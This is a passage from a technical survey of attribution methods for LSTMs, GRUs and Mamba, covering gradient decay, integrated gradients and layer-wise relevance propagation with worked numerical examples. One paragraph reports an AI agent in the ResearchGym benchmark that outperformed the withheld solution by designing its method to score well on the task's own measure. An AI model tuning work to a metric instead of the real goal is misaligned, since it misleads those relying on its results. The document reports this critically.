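The product rules illustrate this complaint. Expanding at the nearest root gives signal-take-all, while expanding at the input itself and sharing the error equally gives the half rule, so the same theory supports two rules that assign half of the relevance at every gate differently. The root $(a_g, 0)$ also falls in the permissive case, because it keeps the gate at its observed value and so moves with the input. The constant $c_j$ stands for everything above the product. The expansion holds it fixed while moving the signal to zero, but the layers above may not respond in the same way over that distance.

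LRP users take the nearest root only at the gate, so this criterion does not remove their freedom in choosing how to divide relevance. In a linear layer it would lead to the $w^2$ rule, which shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values, but the LSTM papers use the epsilon rule there. The Shapley value is better justified because it is the only division that satisfies a fixed set of four axioms, as Sixt and Landgraf note when they compare it with deep Taylor decomposition. This uniqueness holds for a single product with a given baseline but does not carry over to a chain of products.

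## Gradients and integrated gradients through a long recurrence

To reach an early token, a gradient has to pass backward through every later step of the recurrence. Write $s_k = (c_k, h_k)$ for everything an LSTM carries from step $k$ to the next. By the chain rule, the derivative of the last state with respect to the token at position $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial x_t} = J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial s_{k-1}}$$

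Each $J_k$ is a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian. The further back the token, the more Jacobians there are in the product. If each one scaled the gradient by the same factor, the gradient would change as follows:

| Factor per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 14,000 |

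Real Jacobians scale different directions by different amounts and change at every step, so the table only gives a sense of the magnitudes.

### The memory path and the gate paths

Differentiating the LSTM's memory update gives two blocks of the Jacobian:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial c_k}{\partial c_{k-1}} &= \mathrm{diag}(f_k)\\
\frac{\partial c_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} &= \mathrm{diag}\big(i_k(1-g_k^2)\big)W_g + \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{k-1}f_k(1-f_k)\big)W_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(g_k i_k(1-i_k)\big)W_i
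\end{aligned}
$$

The first block is the path through the memory cell. Each step multiplies the gradient by a forget gate below 1, so the gradient can only shrink on this path. The second block contains the paths through the candidate update, the forget gate and the input gate. Another path runs through the output gate into $h_k$. All of these paths involve weight matrices, so they can make the gradient grow.

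The product of the forget gates scales the gradient along the memory path, and it is also the fraction of a stored value that survives the forward pass. A shrinking gradient is therefore not an error in itself. If the gates stay at 0.9, the cell keeps only about 0.003% of what it stored about a token after 100 steps.

Gradients can understate an input's relevance when the model stores information in a form that small input changes do not affect. For example, suppose a single recurrent unit $h_k = \tanh(2h_{k-1})$ receives its input as the starting value $h_0$. It settles near 0.96 from $h_0 = 0.1$ and near $-0.96$ from $h_0 = -0.1$, so it stores the sign of its input indefinitely. But the derivative of $h_{10}$ with respect to $h_0$ at 0.1 is only about 0.00007, because a slightly different starting value leads to the same end state. Gradient × Input therefore gives a score of about 0.000007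 to an input that determined the output. LSTMs can store information in a similar way because their gates and candidate updates depend on $h_{k-1}$.

In Mamba, if we hold the selection parameters fixed, the product of Jacobians has a closed form:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial u_t} = \exp\Big(A\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\Delta_k\Big)B_t$$

The entries of $A$ are negative, so the gradient along this path can only shrink too. With $A = -1$ and a step size of 0.01, 37% of it remains after 100 steps. A single later token with a step size of 5 leaves only 0.7% of what remained. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) attributes this near-reset of the state to large step sizes. *Sessa* (2026) includes a corollary that a Mamba block's end-to-end Jacobians decay exponentially unless the block freezes its state. The corollary is a theoretical result about one block and doesn't test attribution scores.

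The paths through the selection parameters can behave in the opposite way. According to *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025), when one input grows very large, the gradient with respect to the inputs that help set its multiplier $B$ also becomes large. The paper compares this to $f(x, y) = xy$, where the derivative with respect to a small $y$ is huge if $x$ is huge. Multiplying the gradient by the input brings the score for $y$ back to $xy$, but the score for $x$ is also $xy$, so the product is counted twice, as before.

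### Experiments on vanishing saliency

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested how far back gradient scores reach. They generated series of 100 time steps and 100 features from random noise, then added 1 to a block of features in one class and subtracted 1 from it in the other. Nothing else distinguishes the classes, so an accurate classifier must use the block.

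Their saliency score was the absolute value of the gradient. They compared it with the absolute value of the input using weighted Jaccard similarity, which divides the sum of the smaller values at each point by the sum of the larger ones. They also tested an LSTM with "input-cell attention". At each step, this LSTM receives a learned weighted average of all inputs so far, which gives the gradient a short route to early inputs.

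| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Overlap with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The middle row is the informative one. The plain LSTM was nearly always right with the middle block, using information that ended 30 steps before the output, but its gradient scores didn't overlap with that information at all. With the early block it performed near chance, so there was nothing to attribute, and the same was true on three further datasets with differently placed blocks. Even the best overlap in the table is low, partly because the measure also compares the scores with the noise.

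Ismail and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified derivative per step, $o_k(1 - \tanh^2(c_k))f_k$. This overstates the decay because it applies the output gate and the tanh slope at every step, whereas the memory path goes through them only once, at the end. With a forget gate of 0.95 and an output gate and tanh slope of 0.5 each, the gradient factor after ten steps is 0.0000006 by their formula and 0.15 along the memory path. Latching would also let an LSTM remember the block while its gradient vanishes, though they did not test for it.

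Their brain-scan experiment is more convincing. They trained models to identify the task a person was performing from scans that also covered a rest period after the task. Models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet over 70% of the LSTM's top-scoring tenth of features came from that period. Removing the LSTM's top-scoring features reduced its accuracy by 2%, while removing the features that the attention model ranked highest reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The plain gradient had therefore missed features that the LSTM was using.

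Adding attention changes the model, so it doesn't help explain an LSTM that is already trained. Saliency-guided training has the same limitation because it modifies the training procedure. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), a normally trained LSTM again had better scores for late features than for early ones, and saliency-guided training removed the difference. The bias therefore depends on the learned weights, not only on the LSTM's equations.

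*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) found a broader failure. It covered 70 synthetic datasets of 50 time steps and reported results only for models with over 95% accuracy. Masking an LSTM's highest-scoring inputs reduced accuracy along much the same curve as masking inputs in random order. This was true for gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and for methods that remove or permute inputs. Across architectures, the methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly all features at those steps.

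Plain gradients are still used to explain recurrent models. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026) explains an anomaly detector built on a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified relative of the LSTM. It ranks past snapshots by the size of the gradient that reaches them, on the grounds that the gradient "naturally respects the GRU's gating". That is true of the memory path, but the GRU could still store older information in a latch, and ranking by gradient size would then favor recent snapshots.

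### Shattered gradients and noise averaging

Gradients can also become noisy without shrinking. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took networks with a single input number and 200 ReLU units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with no visible relation between the gradients at neighboring inputs.

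"The Shattered Gradients Problem" proves that the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$ in a plain network of $L$ layers. In residual networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of examples, the correlation is about $1/\sqrt{L}$. With ten layers, the correlations are about 0.001 and 0.32.

The proofs cover fully connected ReLU networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce gradient shattering. An LSTM unrolled over 100 steps is a deep network, but it reuses the same weights, and its memory path carries the state forward much as a residual connection does. Balduzzi and colleagues also show that a modified highway network, a feedforward design with gated skip connections, can have gradient correlations that do not fall with depth. So we can't infer from their theorem that an LSTM with open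 forget gates has shattered gradients. Mamba's stacked residual blocks are closer to the residual networks they analyze, and shattering may cause some of the noise in Mamba's gradient scores, but that is a guess.

SmoothGrad might seem the obvious cure, since it averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose the gradients at any two copies have correlation $\rho$. Each gradient is then a shared part with variance $\rho$ plus an independent part with variance $1 - \rho$. Averaging $n$ copies divides the variance of the independent part by $n$, so the ratio of shared part to remaining noise, in standard deviations, is

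$$\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

Ten plain layers give $\rho = 1/1024$. At that value, averaging 50 copies gives a ratio of 0.22, and reaching a ratio of 1 takes about 1,000 copies. For 24 layers, it takes about 17 million. Copies closer to the original input have more strongly correlated gradients, but they also share more of the noise, and averaging doesn't remove shared noise. Averaging also doesn't restore a gradient that is close to zero at every copy. SmoothGrad's poor result on LSTMs in the 2020 benchmark is consistent with these limits, although that test didn't isolate shattering as the cause.

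### Why Gradient × Input can still work on a small LSTM

Gradient × Input can nevertheless give good scores on some LSTMs. The following explanation comes from a derivation, not an experiment. Without biases, a gate $\sigma(a)$ on a signal $s$ adds an error of $a\,\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))\,s$ to the sum of the scores. The error is largest at $a \approx \pm 1.5$, where it is 22% of the signal. At $a = \pm 6$, the gate is almost fully open or closed (0.998 or 0.002), and the error is 1.5%.

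In the Jacobian, every gate path contains a factor $f(1-f)$, $i(1-i)$ or $o(1-o)$. If all the gates are almost fully open or closed, these factors are near zero and the second block reduces to

$$\frac{\partial c_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} \approx \mathrm{diag}\big(i_k(1-g_k^2)\big)W_g$$

Detaching the gates gives the same expression, so when the gates are saturated, Gradient × Input approximates the signal-take-all rule at the products without any change to the backward pass.

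The two methods still differ at tanh, where Gradient × Input loses most of the relevance if the unit is saturated, but at an input of 0.3 it passes on 94% as much as LRP. So Gradient × Input should agree with signal-take-all when the gates are saturated and the signals are small. A small LSTM trained to add up selected numbers could satisfy both conditions, because it needs gates that open for the selected numbers and close for the rest, and a memory that adds almost linearly. A sentiment model doesn't need gates that are almost fully open or closed.

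### How many steps integrated gradients need

Integrated gradients solve the latching problem in principle. For the unit $h_k = \tanh(2h_{k-1})$ with an input of 0.1 and a baseline of zero, the exact integral after ten steps is 0.96, which equals the full change in the output.

Computing that integral is harder. An $m$-step sum approximates it using the gradients at fractions $1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$ of the way from the baseline to the input.

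The recurrence concentrates nearly the whole integral in a tiny part of the path. The unit's derivative is $2^{10} = 1024$ at the start of the path and falls to 3.3 by 5% of the way along. With 20 steps, the first sample comes after the peak and the score is 0.02. With 1,000 steps the score is 0.91, which is about 5% too low.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the scores and the output difference equals the error of this numerical integration. So in general, the scores sum exactly to the output difference only as the number of steps goes to infinity. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error from the slope of the integrand and the squared step lengths. With equal steps, doubling their number halves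 the bound. But a small gap doesn't guarantee that each token's score is right, because errors of opposite sign on two tokens cancel in the total.

Step counts vary a lot between papers. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), 128 steps were enough for AlexNet, an image network. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared nine settings between 100 and 1,500 on language models and chose 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) averaged over 128 reference inputs, using 2,048 steps for five of them and 512 for the rest, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

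With 500 steps, integrated gradients take about 500 times as much computation as Gradient × Input or LRP. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) prefers integrated gradients to occlusion, which deletes tokens one at a time, because the number of steps doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. This reduces computation for a patient history with thousands of entries, but occlusion needs only 21 forward passes for a 20-word sentence. With either method, each pass through a recurrent model takes longer on a longer sequence.

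### The straight path and the choice of baseline

The straight path from the zero embedding to the actual input takes an LSTM through gate values that it may never use on real text. Suppose a token adds a signal to the memory, and each of 100 later tokens gives the forget gate an input of 5. The gate is then 0.993, and 51% of the signal survives to the end. If the gate has no bias and depends only on the current token, its input at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path is $5\alpha$. Halfway along, the gate is 0.92 and only 0.04% survives.

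Assume too that the signal grows linearly along the path. Integrated gradients then assign the first token $\int_0^1 \sigma(5\alpha)^{100}\,d\alpha \approx 0.08$ per unit of signal, out of the 0.51 that reaches the output, and assign the other 0.43 to the 100 tokens that kept the gate open. The total is correct, and those tokens did affect the output. But the split depends on gate values between 0.5 and 0.99, and most of these never occur on real text if the model has learned to hold its gate fully open or fully closed.

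*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a related problem in large language models. Points near the zero baseline are unlike the training data and have large gradients, so they dominate the integral. The paper supports this by comparing an ordinary gradient-based attribution with its path-integrated version.

Other baselines also have problems. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four for RoBERTa, a Transformer trained to fill in masked words: zeros, the embedding of the mask token, the embedding of the padding token and the average embedding. The mask token is a natural choice because the model learns in training that it stands for missing information. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models trained to predict the next token have no equivalent baseline, since they never learn to treat a zero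 or padding embedding as an absence of information. Mamba and LSTM language models are trained this way. An LSTM sentiment classifier usually has no mask token either.

Even with a better baseline, integrated gradients can give relevance to an input that doesn't affect the model's output on realistic data. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes two models that give identical outputs on all realistic data, and in both a certain input should get no relevance. One of them has a nonzero slope along a direction in which the data never vary. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, a temporal version of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all gave that input a nonzero score. The score is a mistake if it is meant to explain the model's behavior on realistic data, but not if it is meant to show any dependence on the input,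 including dependence that appears only for data that never occur.

### Variants for sequences

One way to repair the path is to choose intermediate points close to actual word embeddings, as Sanyal and Ren (2021) do in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*. A sentence made of such points can still be nonsense. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) raises this objection for genetic data, where each value can be valid even though nobody has observed the combination.

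*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) moves one word at a time from a baseline, the mask token's embedding, to its actual embedding, while the other words keep their actual embeddings. Each word needs its own path, so 20 words at 500 steps take 10,000 gradient computations. By completeness, the scores of a word's embedding dimensions sum to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. This difference is the word's occlusion score, which one extra forward pass can compute directly. The method is therefore useful only for getting scores for separate dimensions. Like occlusion, its word scores also double-count products of two words.

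*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight-line path but averages over baselines placed along it. This is equivalent to weighting the gradients along the path, with weights that rise from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input. The unreliable region near zero therefore contributes little to the scores, though they now sum to the output minus an average of the outputs along the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path that avoids regions with large gradients. Neither method is specific to sequences.

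Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) designed *TIMING*, a version of integrated gradients, for time series. They argue that the straight path scales all time steps down together, so it never shows what happens when a value loses its context. Their method leaves randomly chosen segments at their real values and scales the rest up from zero. A point's score is its average attribution over the draws in which it was scaled. The method draws new segments at every step of the path so that it needs only one gradient per step, but this means the scores no longer have to sum to the output difference.

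They tested it mainly on single-layer GRUs with their own measure, cumulative prediction difference, which removes points one at a time in order of absolute score and adds up the size of each change in the output. Earlier tests removed many points at once, which lets positive and negative effects cancel. On hospital records, after 50 removals, the new method scored 0.366 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.342, both with standard errors of 0.021. Holding random single points fixed, instead of segments, gave up to 0.354, so about half of this small gain comes from using segments. The gain was much larger on simulated boiler data (1.578 against 0.752) and negligible on freezer data (0.409 against 0.405).

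Much depends on whether one accepts the measure, which gives a high score to any ordering that makes the output swing back and forth. Jang and colleagues warn that signed methods could exploit this. On a synthetic dataset with known informative points, their method had a recall of 0.434, compared with 0.851 for the competing method ContraLSP, although a model need not use every informative point.

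*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents research problems and withholds the published solutions, included this task. It was the only task in the benchmark on which an agent outperformed the withheld solution. The agent used a different variant of integrated gradients, which attributes the margin between the predicted class and the next-highest-scoring class and filters heavily for positive attribution scores. This result shows that a method can do well on the task's measure without treating time specially. It doesn't establish that attributing the margin gives more faithful attribution scores, because the agent designed its method to do well on that measure.

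## Relevance propagation through an LSTM

An LSTM unrolled over a text is a deep feedforward network that repeats the same operations at every token, so LRP can work backward through it one token at a time. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* breaks each step into linear maps, products of a gate and a signal, and the accumulation $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. It applies the epsilon rule to the linear maps and the sum, and a product rule to each gated product. With the signal-take-all rule, which assigns all relevance to the signal and none to the gate, the backward pass takes only a few equations.

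### The backward pass in order

The forward pass runs first and stores the gates, candidates, memories and outputs of every step. The candidate is $g_t = \tanh(a_t)$, where $a_t = W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g$ is its input. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) lists the backward equations in full. Without stabilizers, these equations amount to the following procedure.

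1. At the output layer, $f_c = \sum_j w_j h_{T,j} + b$. The class under study starts with relevance $f_c$ and all other classes with zero. Entry $j$ of $h_T$ receives $R(h_{T,j}) = w_j h_{T,j}$, and the bias keeps $b$.
2. At the output gate, $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$. The gate gets nothing and tanh passes relevance on unchanged, so $R(c_T) = R(h_T)$.
3. At the memory sum, starting with $t = T$, each entry $j$ divides its relevance between what it kept and what it wrote:

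$$R(c_{t-1,j}) = \frac{f_{t,j}\,c_{t-1,j}}{c_{t,j}}\,R(c_{t,j}), \qquad R(g_{t,j}) = \frac{i_{t,j}\,g_{t,j}}{c_{t,j}}\,R(c_{t,j})$$

4. At the candidate's linear map, the relevance of $g_t$ goes to the current embedding and the previous output, and the bias $b_g$ keeps its own share:

$$R(x_{t,d}) = \sum_j \frac{U_{g,jd}\,x_{t,d}}{a_{t,j}}\,R(g_{t,j}), \qquad R(h_{t-1,d}) = \sum_j \frac{W_{g,jd}\,h_{t-1,d}}{a_{t,j}}\,R(g_{t,j})$$

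5. The relevance of $h_{t-1}$ passes through its output gate and tanh, as in item 2, and joins the relevance already on $c_{t-1}$. Items 3 and 4 then repeat for step $t-1$, until the first token.

The addition in item 5 has to happen before step $t-1$ splits its memory, or the earlier tokens lose part of their scores.

In a model with two classes, the choice of starting value matters because softmax depends only on the difference between the two class scores. Training therefore does little to keep evidence for one class out of the other's score. A word like "great" might mainly lower the negative score, and an explanation of the positive score alone would then understate the word's importance. Poerner and colleagues suggest training with a single sigmoid output. For a model that already has two outputs, starting from the difference between the two scores has the same effect.

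### How much each step wrote into the final memory

If the candidate $g_t$ depends only on the current token, no relevance returns through $h_{t-1}$ and the equations have a closed form. The chapter makes this simplification. The gates can still depend on $h_{t-1}$ because they receive no relevance.

For a single memory cell, dividing the memory equation by $c_{t-1}$ gives

$$\frac{R(c_{t-1})}{c_{t-1}} = f_t\,\frac{R(c_t)}{c_t}$$

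Going back from the last step, each step adds one forget gate to the product. Multiplying by $i_t g_t$ then gives the relevance of the candidate at step $t$:

$$R(g_t) = \frac{\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\, i_t\, g_t}{c_T}\;R(c_T)$$

All the intermediate memories cancel. Unrolling the forward recurrence from $c_0 = 0$ gives $c_T = \sum_t \big(\prod_{k>t} f_k\big)\,i_t g_t$, so the fractions sum to 1. Each fraction is the share of the final memory that came from that step. A fraction can be negative or exceed 1 if the steps' contributions have opposite signs.

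According to the chapter, the product of forget gates tends to shrink exponentially, so only the few most recent steps receive relevance unless the gate equals one. The number of steps depends heavily on the gate's value. A contribution halves in about 7 steps at 0.9 and in about 69 at 0.99. The decay matches what the cell has forgotten, as it does for the gradient along the memory path.

Here is an example with one memory cell and three tokens.

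| Step | $f_t$ | $i_t$ | $g_t$ | Kept: $f_t c_{t-1}$ | Written: $i_t g_t$ | $c_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

If the last output gate is 0.8 and the output weight is 3, with no bias, the output is $3 \times 0.8 \times \tanh(0.5) = 1.109$, and $c_3$ receives all of it as relevance. Step 3 added 0.32 of the 0.50 in $c_3$, so its candidate gets $0.64 \times 1.109 = 0.710$, and $c_2$ gets the remaining 0.399.

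At step 2 the memory is 0.20, the sum of 0.36 kept from $c_1$ and −0.16 newly written. The written part gets a relevance of $-0.8 \times 0.399 = -0.319$, and $c_1$ gets $1.8 \times 0.399 = 0.719$, all of which goes to the first candidate. The scores for the three steps are 0.719, −0.319 and 0.710, which sum to 1.109 up to rounding. The closed form gives the same score for step 1, since its fraction is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.72 / 0.50 = 0.648$ and $0.648 \times 1.109 = 0.719$.

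### The relevance that returns through the previous output

In a standard LSTM, the candidate also depends on $h_{t-1}$, so the closed form no longer gives the token scores. Suppose every value in the table stays the same, but $h_{t-1}$ enters the candidate with weight 1 and the first two output gates are 0.5.

The candidate's input at step 3 is then 0.424, of which $h_2$ supplies 0.099 and the token 0.325. So $h_2$ receives 0.165 of the candidate's relevance of 0.710, which brings the relevance of $c_2$ to $0.399 + 0.165 = 0.565$. Step 2 splits this into −0.452 for its candidate and 1.016 for $c_1$.

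The candidate at step 2 had an input of −0.424, the sum of 0.308 from $h_1$ and −0.732 from the second token. Dividing −0.452 in those proportions gives +0.329 to $h_1$ and −0.781 to the token.

| Token | Score without the return path | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.719 | 1.345 |
| 2 | −0.319 | −0.781 |
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.544 |
| Sum | 1.109 | 1.109 |

(Because of rounding, each column's entries add up to within 0.001 of its stated sum.) The second column is reasonable because the first token also affected the candidate through $h_1$. The second token alone would have produced a candidate of $\tanh(-0.732) = -0.62$, and the first token raised it to −0.4. The first token's relevance should therefore include this effect as well as its own direct contribution to the cell state.

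The return path also lets LRP handle information a network stores by latching. In the unit $h_k = \tanh(2h_{k-1})$ started at 0.1, Gradient × Input gives the starting value almost nothing. LRP with $\epsilon = 0$ passes the full relevance through each tanh and each multiplication by 2, so the starting value receives the whole output as relevance, about 0.96 once the unit has settled, however many steps follow. This unit has only one input; with more, LRP would split the relevance at each step in proportion to each input's contribution to the sum.

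### What the other product rules do over many steps

A wrong split at one gate might have little effect, but the memory passes through a forget gate at every token. The half rule gives half of the relevance of $f_t c_{t-1}$ to the forget gate, so after $k$ steps the direct memory path carries only $2^{-k}$ of the relevance it would carry under signal-take-all. After ten steps that is about 0.1%. This loss occurs even when the gate is exactly 1 and the LSTM copies the memory unchanged.

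The forget-gate product describes what the model did to the stored value, while the extra factor of $2^{-k}$ comes from the rule. Checking conservation doesn't reveal the difference. In the three-token example without the return path, applying the half rule at every gate, including the output gate, leaves the three candidates with 0.045, −0.040 and 0.177, and the remaining 0.927 goes to the gates. That relevance then passes to the gates' inputs, including the tokens near the end of the text. Some of it returns to the memory through $h_{t-1}$, so an early token's total score falls by less than the direct path suggests.

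The other rules depend on the value in the memory. The table gives the fraction of the relevance of $f_t c_{t-1}$ that stays on the memory, relative to signal-take-all, if the gate and the memory are each roughly constant over time.

| Rule | Gate | Memory | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | any | any | 1 | 1 |
| Half | any | any | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Absolute-value proportional | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.00002 |
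| Proportional | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.00002 |
| Proportional | 0.99 | −0.9 | −10 | 10,000,000,000 |

The last row shows a problem specific to recurrence. An LSTM cell is designed to hold its value, so if its memory stays near −0.9 while the gate is open, the denominator $z_g + z_s$ is close to zero at every token. In a feedforward network, such a near-cancellation between gate and signal would be a chance event at one unit.

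The Shapley argument for splitting relevance equally between a gate and its signal doesn't justify halving it at every gate, even if signal-take-all is too extreme in giving the gates none. Step $t$ contributes to $c_T$ through a single product of the candidate, its input gate and $k$ later forget gates. With a zero baseline, the Shapley value divides this product equally among its $k + 2$ factors, so the candidate gets one twelfth for $k = 10$. Applying the half rule at each gate gives it only $2^{-11}$, or about 0.05%. In the chapter's word-removal tests on film reviews, the half rule and both proportional rules did almost no better than random scores, plausibly because they dilute relevance along the memory.

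### Near-zero sums, stabilizers and biases

LRP divides by $c_t$ and $a_t$, and both can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions cancel. Under signal-take-all with $\epsilon = 0$ this is less dangerous than it looks. Let $q(z) = R(z)/z$ be the relevance of a unit per unit of its value. The rules then become

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{linear map or sum:}\quad & q(z_i) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,q(z_j)\\
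\text{gate times signal:}\quad & q(z_s) = z_g\,q(z_g z_s)\\
\text{tanh:}\quad & q(a) = \frac{\tanh(a)}{a}\,q(\tanh(a))
\end{aligned}
$$

The recursion starts with $q(h_{T,j}) = w_j$. A near-zero sum appears in a denominator only in $\tanh(a)/a$, which approaches 1 as $a$ approaches 0. A sum close to zero has proportionally little relevance, which cancels the effect of dividing by it. If contributions of 0.50 and −0.49 add up to 0.01 and $q = 3$, the sum's relevance is 0.03 and the scores are 1.50 and −1.47. An implementation still has to avoid dividing zero by zero when $a = 0$.

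The chapter warns more generally that LRP has numerical problems when contributions cancel. The warning applies when the relevance arriving at a sum doesn't shrink with the sum. Examples are the linear map of a sigmoid gate that receives relevance, and the proportional rule, whose denominator is $z_g + z_s$.

The stabilizer $\epsilon$ limits the damage by absorbing relevance. When a sum has size $|z|$, the stabilizer multiplies the total relevance it passes on by $|z|/(|z| + \epsilon)$. Along the memory, this factor applies once per token. If the memory stays about the same size, the direct path keeps the following fraction of its relevance.

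| Size of $c_t$ | $\epsilon$ | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% | 3.5% | about 0 |

A value of 0.001 does little harm in a 20-word sentence, but it may bias the scores against early tokens in a long document. The last row is relevant because the chapter used $\epsilon = 0.2$ for the proportional rule on film reviews and 0.001 for the other three rules. Seven values between 0.001 and 1 were tested, and the smallest numerically stable one was used.

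Even with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the memory's relevance still triples in size at each step in the example with a gate of 0.99 and a memory of −0.9. The gate's share is now 3.4 and the memory's is −3.1, so they sum to 0.31 instead of 1. The stabilizer could therefore explain part of the rule's poor result on film reviews, but not all of it, because the rule also failed on the chapter's arithmetic tasks, where $\epsilon$ was zero.

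Biases absorb relevance too. Only two kinds matter under signal-take-all, the candidate's $b_g$ and the output layer's $b$, because the gates' biases sit behind gates that receive nothing. In their 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues included a factor $\delta$ that can return the absorbed relevance. With $\delta = 1$, an input $i$ of a linear unit with $N$ inputs receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij} + \frac{1}{N}\big(\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j) + b_j\big)}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

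These messages sum to exactly $R_j$. The returned part goes equally to all inputs, whatever they contributed, so embedding entries of zero and the zero initial states $h_0$ and $c_0$ get nonzero relevance. Setting $\delta = 1$ is questionable for the explanation itself but useful for testing an implementation, because the token scores plus the relevance left on the initial states must then sum to the output.

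### Bidirectional LSTMs and GRUs

A bidirectional LSTM has two LSTMs, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and the final outputs of both feed the output layer. Item 1 of the backward pass therefore divides $f_c$ among the entries of both final outputs. The backward pass then runs separately through each LSTM, from the last token that LSTM read to the first, and a token's score is the sum of its scores from the two LSTMs.

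Forget gates affect how relevance scores spread over a text. If every forget gate is 0.9 and all 20 words of a sentence write equally strongly, the left-to-right LSTM weights the first word by $0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$ and the last by 1. The right-to-left LSTM reverses these weights. If both contribute equally, the first and last words each get 1.14 and the tenth gets 0.74. Higher scores at the start and end of a heatmap may therefore reflect forgetting in the two directions rather than anything about those words.

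The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate memory cell and no output gate. Its state is

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot g_t, \qquad g_t = \tanh\big(W(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + U x_t + b\big)$$

with an update gate $z_t$ and a reset gate $r_t$, both sigmoids. The factor $1 - z_t$ is one minus a sigmoid, which is itself a sigmoid with the sign of its input flipped, so signal-take-all treats it as a gate. Writing $a_t$ for the input of the tanh, the equations of Poerner and colleagues become

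$$
\begin{aligned}
R(g_{t,j}) &= \frac{(1 - z_{t,j})\,g_{t,j}}{h_{t,j}}\,R(h_{t,j})\\
R(h_{t-1,j}) &= \frac{z_{t,j}\,h_{t-1,j}}{h_{t,j}}\,R(h_{t,j}) + \sum_k \frac{W_{kj}\,r_{t,j}\,h_{t-1,j}}{a_{t,k}}\,R(g_{t,k})
\end{aligned}
$$

when $\epsilon = 0$. The two terms in the second line are the direct path and the return path of the LSTM. If the candidate depends only on the current token, the share of step $t$ is $\big(\prod_{k>t} z_k\big)(1 - z_t)\,g_t / h_T$. Writing and forgetting are tied together here. A step with $z_t = 0.1$ writes 90% of its candidate and removes 90% of the contributions of all earlier tokens, whereas an LSTM can open its input gate and its forget gate at the same time.

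Poerner and colleagues also cover quasi-recurrent networks, which compute gates and candidates with a convolution over the current word and the few before it (five words in total in their models). The candidates are not computed from $h_{t-1}$, so the closed form is exact when only the final state feeds the output. Each candidate's relevance then spreads over the five words in its window.

### DeepLIFT and the baseline's gates

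DeepLIFT, published in 2017 by Shrikumar and colleagues, resembles LRP but explains the difference between the output and the output on a baseline input. Its Rescale rule for a linear unit, written with bars for values from the baseline run, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(z_i - \bar z_i)\,w_{ij}}{z_j - \bar z_j}\,R_j$$

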